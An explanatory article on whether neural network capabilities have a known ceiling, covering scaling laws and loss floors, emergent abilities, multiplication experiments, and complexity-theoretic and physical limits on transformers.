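# Whether neural network capabilities have a known ceiling: emergent abilities, plateaus and the limits of prediction

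## What a ceiling on capability would mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure tunes using examples. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that work on text, and they have improved quickly. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recalled that in five years they had gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to doing mathematics at the level of early doctoral students. Much of the gain came with scale, meaning how many adjustable numbers the network has, how much data it learns from and how much computation its training takes. Nobody has established whether this growth has an upper limit, or where that limit would be. The problem has three parts: whether more scale keeps producing new abilities, why abilities appear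 in a network at all, and how to forecast while the limit remains unknown.

### How a language model acquires its abilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and the strength of each connection is a parameter, or weight. Most leading models use the transformer design, in which an attention mechanism lets the model use relevant information from earlier positions in the text when it processes each token.

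The parameters start out random. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage of real text, and the training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more likely. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. It would be zero if the model put probability 1 on every true token, and it is higher when the model spreads its probability over many continuations. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, judges that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training on that scale uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks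 or months.

Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then train further. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Success can be judged by people or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. Many recent models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer. Each written step adds computation, and the model can draw on what it has already written, so it can solve harder problems with the same parameters by writing for longer.

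Programmers specify the structure of a neural network and its learning procedure, but they do not enter its skills. They find out what the model can do by testing it after training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with a car, whose behaviour people can more or less explain from its parts. No comparable explanation exists for a language model's skill at law or algebra, so nobody can work out the limit of that skill from the design.

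### Four limits under one name

People use the word "ceiling" for at least four different limits. A network can compute only so much, even with the best possible parameters. A training method finds only some of the possible parameter settings. Data, chips, electricity and money limit how far anyone can scale up the method. And a test can measure only so much skill. A claim that AI has hit a ceiling means little unless the speaker says which limit they mean, because evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

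Long multiplication, which language models have long been bad at, shows how far a network's performance can fall below what its architecture can learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer from random parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers. When the 80,800 training examples contained only the question and the answer, it got about 1% of products right, and 60 passes through the data gave no better result than 13. The researchers then trained an identical network on examples with the intermediate sums written out, deleting a few more of the written steps on each pass until only the question and answer remained. This procedure, called implicit chain of thought, forces the network to do internally the steps it first wrote out. The second network solved all 1,000 unseen problems.

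| Network | Training | Whole answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | Question and answer only | about 1% |
| 12 layers | Question and answer only | about 1% |
| 2 layers | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | Question and answer, plus an added exercise: predict the running sum behind each digit | 99% |

The training method therefore caused the 1% ceiling. A two-layer network can multiply four-digit numbers if it has the right parameters, but the method failed to find them, and increasing the number of layers to twelve did not help.

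The middle digits of the product are the hardest to learn. The units digit depends on a single pair of digits, one from each number, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen pairs, because the carries from every column to its right feed into it. Trained on questions and answers alone, the network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third from the right, but the loss on the middle digits levelled off. Bai and colleagues diagnose this as a local optimum, a setting of the parameters from which small adjustments bring no improvement. They conclude that scaling does not help. Their evidence supports this for the step from two layers to twelve, but they also cite an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%, which is rather different from levelling off at 1%.

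Data and computation both constrain how a model can multiply long numbers. There are 81 products of two one-digit numbers and 8,100 of two two-digit numbers, few enough that *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors, includes every one in its dataset. There are 81 million products of two four-digit numbers and about 8 × 10^29 of two fifteen-digit numbers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds roughly 10^13 tokens of high-quality text. No dataset could list the answers to every fifteen-digit problem, so a model that reliably multiplies numbers that long must have acquired some procedure. Carrying out the procedure also takes computation. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² digit products, so a chain of thought that writes them all out grows from 16 entries at four digits to 225 at fifteen, and the extra tokens raise the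 cost of running the model.

The cost is higher for AI as a whole. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in computation alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If this spending doesn't bring in revenue, companies may cut it, which the survey lists as a potential ceiling on progress. That ceiling would be real, but it would depend on what investors are willing to fund, and a sufficiently cheap new training method could lift it without changing what networks can compute.

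The two-layer network got about 1% of its products right but about 81% of the individual digits, so marking only whole products hid its partial skill. Test scores can also be misleading at the top of the scale. *LLM Mental Math* is an informal online check of models on products of up to nine digits by nine. In May 2025 no model solved the hardest item, but the answer key for that item was wrong because the software that computed it had rounded the result. In June 2026, with the key corrected, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35. The older models were not retested, so nobody knows how much of their earlier failure was due to the faulty key. The perfect scores don't show whether the newer models can multiply twelve-digit numbers, because the test stops at nine digits.

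Models still fail to multiply longer numbers reliably. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the frontier models, the most capable in the comparison, stayed above 50% through eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models collapsed at four digits and all of them failed at fifteen. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, an October 2026 preprint, still describes multi-digit multiplication as brittle "even for frontier models". These findings are compatible with the perfect scores because the models and problems were different. But anyone who had set the limit at a particular number of digits would have had to keep raising it. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while the newer o1, which writes out its reasoning, struggled mainly beyond nine digits.

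Users also seldom use a neural network on its own. Developers wrap models in software that may let them search the web or run programs. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell well below 100% accuracy on plain addition as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to execute code. Bai and colleagues warn that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be relying on tools. A system can therefore do things that its network cannot do alone, so its successes may reveal little about the network.

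### An unknown limit and no limit

Two kinds of evidence could turn a suspected ceiling into a known one. A derivation would show, from the structure of the network or from logic or physics, that no training could get past a given point. Without one, a measured limit would have to persist while people tried new methods to overcome it. The 1% in the multiplication experiment shows why persistence matters. Neither more training nor more layers, the obvious things to try, moved it, but presenting the same problems differently removed it entirely.

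Evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, as CSET notes, and people may find simple techniques for drawing out more skill long after a model's training has ended. For example, asking models to think step by step made them much better at mathematics without changing their parameters. A capability, then, is a kind of task that a model can do at a stated success rate when someone prompts or trains it to do so. A model may therefore fail a test because the tester prompted or trained it poorly.

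Even a correctly derived limit applies only to what it describes. In Carlini's example, physics rules out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, but the transistor made that limit irrelevant to computing.

Carlini's main comparison is with a plan to reach the moon by building ever taller towers, which fails for reasons that known physical laws explain. For language models he finds no such law, only a series of limits that people expected the models never to pass, several of which they have since passed at least in part. One of these limits was based on computational depth. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only so many steps, so it should fail on any problem that needs more. Chain of thought weakened this argument because it lets a model use many tokens, rather than one, to prepare an answer. Carlini proposed another limit himself around 2021, when it seemed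 obvious to him that next-token prediction would never produce coherent responses longer than a few paragraphs.

He still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth in capability, though he admits to having "no earthly idea" what it will be. His only reason is that technologies scaled up across many orders of magnitude tend to run into problems that nobody foresaw. That is a reasonable basis for expecting some limit but a very poor one for estimating where it is. "No known ceiling" describes the state of the evidence, and it is a much weaker claim than that the networks have no ceiling at all, which is hard to believe literally of finite machines on finite budgets. But a forecaster can be certain that some limit exists without knowing whether it lies just above today's models or far above human skill.

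Carlini is unsure whether the burden of proof falls on the person who expects a trend that has held for six orders of magnitude to hold for three more, or on the person who expects it to break. Bengio and colleagues describe such trends as empirical regularities with no mathematical guarantee. They say the trends may fail at levels of compute or data beyond those tried so far, and that researchers cannot reliably predict where returns will start to diminish.

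### Emergent abilities

In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

The word also has an older, looser sense in the study of complex systems, where it describes things like an ant colony or a market, whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. CSET observes that everything a neural network learns is emergent in this sense, and nothing about ceilings follows from that. The narrower sense matters here because it affects whether a ceiling can be predicted. If abilities grew smoothly with scale, a forecaster could track each one, notice when its growth began to flatten, and estimate where it would stop. But if abilities arrive without warning, the limits of today's largest models are a weak guide to the limits of their successors,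 and nobody can tell in advance which ability will be the last to arrive, though past surprises do not guarantee more.

How often abilities arrive this way is disputed, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers also disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. In their example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Testers who had kept to the old prompt would have set the limit of those models too low.

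## What mathematical theory rules out

A theorem about neural networks holds for every network that meets its assumptions, including networks nobody has built yet. If a theorem set a limit just above what today's models can do, that limit would be a known ceiling. Several theorems do set limits, but their practical importance depends on which networks they cover and how far the limits are from anything a user would notice.

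### Universal approximation

The best-known theorem is an encouraging one. In 1989 Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, state the result for a network that computes

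g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, A and C hold the weights, b holds one offset per unit, and σ is a fixed function that each unit applies to its total. For any continuous function f, bounded region of inputs and tolerance ε, some number of units with some setting of the weights will keep g(x) within ε of f(x) throughout the region. This holds for any continuous σ that is not a polynomial. If σ were a cubic, for example, the network could only produce polynomials of degree three or less.

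The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't limit the number of units needed. Yun and colleagues proved a similar theorem for transformers in 2020. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that this result suffers from the "curse of dimensionality", meaning the size required can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a crude method that divides each input's range into ten intervals produces 100 cells for two inputs and 10^20 for twenty.

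The theorem also doesn't show how to find the weights, which was the whole difficulty in the multiplication experiment. With the right weights, a two-layer network could multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training left it at 1% accuracy. The theorem guarantees the approximation only inside the chosen region, so a network that multiplies perfectly up to 9,999 may give any output for larger numbers. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, accept that the obstacle is not what a network can represent.

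### What a transformer can do in one pass

Universal approximation theorems apply to a network that can grow while its number of inputs stays fixed, but a language model has a fixed number of layers and its input text can get longer.

Suppose there are five cups in a row and a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups in one of the 120 possible ways. Finding the final order means composing a list of permutations. One person could update the order after each instruction, so 1,000 instructions would take 1,000 consecutive steps. A team could finish sooner by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, with each member combining a different pair at the same time. This would leave 500 instructions after one round and a single one after ten. A million instructions would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but a transformer has the same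 number of layers however long the list is.

Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits. In a threshold circuit, each gate takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when the longest chain of gates from input to output stays within a fixed length for all inputs, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in constant time. Multiplying two whole numbers of any length is one of them.

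Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume "log precision", meaning that for an input of n tokens, the length in bits of each number inside the network is proportional to log n, which is enough to point to any position in the text. The proof turns the network into a circuit. The network processes all positions in a layer at the same time, and threshold gates can carry out each operation, including the averaging that attention needs, in a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

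The cup problem almost certainly lies outside TC⁰. It belongs to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to log n. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth threshold circuit for the cups would yield one for every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists doubt that such a circuit exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

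Most of the impossibility results for one-pass transformers, including the one for solving linear equations, rest on conjectures of this kind. The permanent of a matrix is an exception. It is a sum with one term for every way of picking entries so that each row and each column contains exactly one of them. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Allender that TC⁰ circuits cannot compute it if a sufficiently simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, reports that Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened their own bound to circuits of that kind. So no one-pass transformer with log precision can compute the permanent of matrices of every size, even if the conjectures are false.

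The limit on what transformers can compute depends on the precision assumed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits cannot even decide whether most of their input bits are 1. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) studies transformers that receive blank extra tokens, and compares the effects of precision and width, the amount of information the network holds at each position. Transformers with logarithmic precision and constant width are more powerful than those with constant precision and logarithmic width. Real models use 16 or 32 bits whatever the length of the text, so it is hard to say which idealisation describes them best.

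People using a model also probably wouldn't run into the TC⁰ limit. If a network could do one round of merging per layer, 20 layers would handle a million cup instructions and 40 would handle a trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results apply only to "large enough" inputs and do not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems of modest length. The limit also cannot explain why models fail at fifteen-digit multiplication, because multiplication is in TC⁰.

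Merrill and Sabharwal saw a possible weakness in scaling itself. Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the computation runs in parallel, but this parallelism also makes the computation shallow. Making a one-pass transformer bigger will never take it out of TC⁰, and Merrill and Sabharwal conjectured that any equally parallel design would face similar limits. But their theorem does not cover models that read back their own output, as a model does when it writes a chain of thought.

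### Writing out the steps

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can solve the cup problem the way a single person would. It writes down the order of the cups after the first instruction, then uses that order and the next instruction to work out the next order, and so on through the list. Each step takes the same few operations however long the list is, and a thousand instructions take about a thousand written steps.

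*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends this to every computation. It uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer does not store the tape, so to read the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the recorded moves to find that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote then. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens.

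An ordinary computer can also run the transformer. To generate each token, it must process all the earlier ones, so generating t tokens from an input of length n takes roughly t² + n² operations, which is polynomial in n if t is. Together, the two directions show that transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve exactly the problems in P, those that computers can solve in polynomial time. The table combines this result with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

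| Written steps for an input of length n | What a log-precision transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | The cup problem and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

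Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses simplified attention, which averages equally over the highest-scoring positions, and a slightly modified normalisation step. Some of this idealisation has since proved unnecessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, can also simulate any Turing machine if their chains of thought have no length limit.

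The limit on what a transformer can solve keeps rising with the length of its chain of thought, though, so no fixed allowance of steps is enough for every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that raising the allowance from r(n) steps to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, always lets a transformer solve new problems, provided that r(n) is at least n and reasonably well behaved. Earlier simulations between transformers and Turing machines already implied that going from r to r⁹ adds power. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap by showing that if one small increase added nothing, the next would add nothing either, and so on up to r⁹, which would contradict the earlier result.

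Longer chains cost more to run, so resources limit what a deployed model can do. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² steps is a million tokens long, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can take in at once. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice.

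All of these results are about the best possible parameters. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating these results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. The measured gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning are better evidence about that behaviour than any of these theorems.

### Errors that no model can avoid

Even with an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can do no more than a computer can, and some tasks are beyond every computer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue from the theory of computation that language models will always make errors. In their paper, "hallucination" means any wrong answer, though the word usually means a fluent but false statement.

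The proof adapts Cantor's diagonal argument, which he used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of all the models under consideration, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then constructs an imaginary world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on every later one, so it gets infinitely many questions wrong. A program could still compute the right answers in this world.

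The theorem covers every architecture, training method and prompt. But the proof constructs a hypothetical world in which the correct answers are defined to differ from the models' answers, and nothing in the proof suggests that our world is like that. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model can avoid errors on unfamiliar questions by never answering them, and that the theorem does not apply to models that consult outside sources such as databases or calculators.

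Models cannot always solve some natural problems, such as deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, because no algorithm can do so in every case. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) replies to lists of such problems that humans cannot always solve them either, for the same reasons, and that a model can admit that it doesn't know. The diagonal argument assumes only that a program could reproduce the model's answers, so it also applies to a pocket calculator and, if human thought is computable, to people. Limits shared by every computable reasoner are therefore not evidence that models will stop short of human ability.

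Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs that almost never come up. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a billion characters, but nobody asks questions that long. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, given some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Bowen Xu adds that real inputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a large enough dataset could in theory contain them all.

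Neither reply gives engineers much reassurance. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the right answers relate to one another, so their guarantee holds only if the data cover nearly all the inputs likely to come up. No dataset could list even the products of all pairs of fifteen-digit numbers. A model that does well with less data must have picked up some regularity, and the diagonal argument has no bearing on how many regularities training can find.

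### Claims that learning must fail

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that nobody can build a human-like AI by training it on examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a response to them, describes the learning problem they considered. The learner receives samples of situations paired with behaviours and has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that picks a suitable behaviour more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that this is intractable because an efficient solution would also solve another problem known to be intractable.

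Intractability in this sense means that no efficient method works for every possible source of examples. Some sources are surely impossible to learn from efficiently, such as one that encrypts the right behaviour with a secret key. A proof that rules out human-like AI would have to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn from as these sources. Written text is a large sample of human behaviour, and language models already predict it far better than chance.

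Landgrebe and Smith base their impossibility claim on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so the past is a fair sample of the future. This fails in their example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of that stake left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic in a much less orderly way, so training data can never be an adequate sample of what a model will meet later, and a low training error does not guarantee that the model will perform well on it.

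They are right that there is no guarantee, but that does not prove that the model will fail. People also learn from limited past experience and have to act in a changing world. Bowen Xu also thinks that such errors are inevitable, and that neither humans nor machines can generalise without them.

### The best possible agent

A different approach is to describe the most intelligent agent that could exist and treat it as the upper bound. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, start from a measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It scores an agent π by how much reward it can expect across all computable environments:

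Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Simpler environments therefore count for more. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, it gets about a thousandth of the weight.

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, favoring simpler ones as the score does. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including the value of what the action might teach it. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none can have a higher weighted average across all of them.

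This is a ceiling on machine intelligence, but nobody can calculate where it is. Finding K(μ) requires knowing which shorter programs would eventually produce the environment and which would run for ever. No algorithm can decide that in general, so the score is uncomputable for AIXI and for any real model. Programs can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but without knowing AIXI's score, nobody can tell how far below it they are. Brute-force approximations also need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily. Even an exact score would not show whether an agent could do a particular job in our world, because the score averages over all computable worlds.

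Genewein and colleagues think the framework gives some support to the idea that current methods can go a long way, because pre-training on internet text resembles a limited version of AIXI's prediction method. They describe this argument as neither complete nor conclusive, and they allow that fundamental shortcomings of today's methods may soon become apparent. They also consider it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. Much of their case rests on the advantages of digital hardware, such as speed, memory and perfect copying. These advantages are reasons to doubt a plateau at the human level in particular, and Genewein and colleagues don't propose a limit at any other level.

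### Physical limits

Physics limits how fast signals can travel, how much information fits in a given space and how little energy a computation can use. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. If each of the 10^26 operations in a very large training run erased a thousand bits, the minimum for the whole run would be about 80 kilowatt-hours, which one 700-watt AI chip uses in five days. Actual runs on that scale use many thousands of chips for much longer, so they are far from reaching this limit.

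Genewein and colleagues list such physical limits alongside those from complexity theory and logic. They concede that the list does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligent AI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. It is no more help in predicting the next generation of language models. The proven limits allow for networks far better than today's, but they do not show how much of that improvement training will achieve.

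## The loss curve and its unknown floor

When language models' loss is plotted against their scale, the points usually fall on a smooth curve, so researchers can forecast a larger model's loss well from the losses of small models. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. The curve has to flatten eventually, because nobody could guess every word of an unfamiliar text, and the level it flattens towards is the loss floor. If forecasters knew the floor, they could work out how much better at prediction language models can still become, but the published estimates are extrapolations, and they differ.

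### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between about a thousand and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. When a model had plenty of data and trained for long enough, its loss depended on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

N₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10^-0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Similar formulas gave a reduction of about 20% for ten times as much data and 11% for ten times as much compute, provided that nothing else limited the model's performance. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

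This formula has no floor, because if every tenfold increase removed 16% of the loss, enough of them would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that this could not go on for ever, and that their own formulas contradicted each other at large scale. Above about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula for compute predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows. They conjectured that the crossing point, at a loss of about 1.7, might mark the best performance transformers could reach, but warned that its position could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The largest training runs now use more than a hundred times as much compute as the crossing point, and the models have kept improving.

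Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) put the floor into the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the floor.

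DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a parameter term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25, so more text could lower its loss far more than more parameters could. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan's formulas had implied that most extra compute should go toward adding parameters. The loss curve they described therefore depended partly on the training method, and a better method produced a lower curve.

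### Two floors from one set of experiments

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 measurements from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the same formula to them. They report in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fit these points badly. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Borgeaud later explained that the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit.

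Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, illustrates the size of the correction. With Hoffmann's constants, N^0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by 4,870 is 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by 2,520 is 0.163. The other column gives the same calculation with the replication's constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
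| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Distance from the floor | about 0.25 | about 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two formulas predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, but their estimates of its distance from the floor differ by more than a third. Nearly all of the difference comes from the data term, which is very sensitive to its exponent. Changing b from 0.28 to 0.285 in Hoffmann's formula, with everything else fixed, lowers that term from 0.163 to 0.142.

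Under both sets of constants, the loss approaches its floor without reaching it, but the compute needed to get closer differs. One way to halve the remaining distance is to halve both the parameter term and the data term. With Hoffmann's constants, this takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data, or about 90 times the compute, since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With the replication's constants, it takes about 50 times the compute.

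### Why the curve does not reveal its floor

The replication is the better of the two fits. Besiroglu and colleagues give their floor a standard error of only about 0.03, but that margin is valid only if the formula is exactly right and remains so at scales nobody has tried. The measurements cannot confirm either assumption.

Two invented curves show the difficulty. Both start at the same loss and follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the distance from the floor by a fixed fraction. That fraction is 70% for the curve with a floor of 1.8 and about 77% for the curve with a floor of 1.5.

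| Tenfold increases in scale | Loss with a floor of 1.8 | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.61 |

Across the first hundredfold increase, the curves stay within about 0.015 of each other. Measurements from that range would fit a low floor with slow progress about as well as a high floor with fast progress, and small measurement errors could determine which appeared to fit better. The curves separate clearly only after several more tenfold increases, when the experiments become very expensive.

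Precise data over a wide range would help distinguish between these two curves, but would not rule out a curve of a different shape, such as one that follows the formula for ten orders of magnitude and then bends.

### The entropy of text

The floor is a property of the text, so someone could in principle estimate it without training a large model. In information theory, it is the entropy of the text, the average unpredictability of the next symbol for a predictor that makes perfect use of everything before it. Claude Shannon tried to measure it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had people guess the next letter until they got it right, and counted their guesses. With 100 letters of context, he put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1978 Cover and King asked people to bet on the next letter instead, and estimated the entropy at about 1.3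 bits.

Losses use natural logarithms, so one bit equals a loss of 0.693. If a token averages four characters, Shannon's range corresponds to a loss of 1.7 to 3.6 per token. Both fitted floors are near the bottom of that range, and Chinchilla's own loss is far below the top. The comparison is rough because Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, while Hoffmann's models also predicted capitals, punctuation, numbers and some computer code.

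An upper bound on the entropy of text is easy to find, because no predictor's long-run average loss can be lower than the entropy. Each better model therefore reduces this upper bound. A lower bound is much harder to get, because it requires showing that no predictor could achieve a smaller loss. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 assumes that his guessers tried letters in their true order of likelihood, which real people only approximate.

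Real networks may also be unable to reach the entropy. If a document gives the product of two enormous primes and then the primes themselves, smallest first, the product determines every digit that follows, so those digits add nothing to the entropy. But nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers that large, so the digits would look random to any network that could run on real hardware. Hoffmann's models also processed only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and a model that could use a whole book as context would predict some of the words better. The E in a scaling law is therefore the floor for one kind of network, trained in one way on one kind of text, and the entropy could be well below it.

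### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their losses, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He reports log-perplexity, another name for loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

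The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of the training data, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is much easier to predict than prose because it repeats names and follows rigid syntax. The losses are therefore far below 1.69, but they don't contradict either floor fitted to Hoffmann's data.

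| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the true token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to problems that had resisted mathematicians |
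| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that he does not name |

The probabilities are geometric means, calculated from the losses on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms. Small changes in them compound over a passage. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability that the model assigns to a 100-token passage of real code rises by a factor of about three million.

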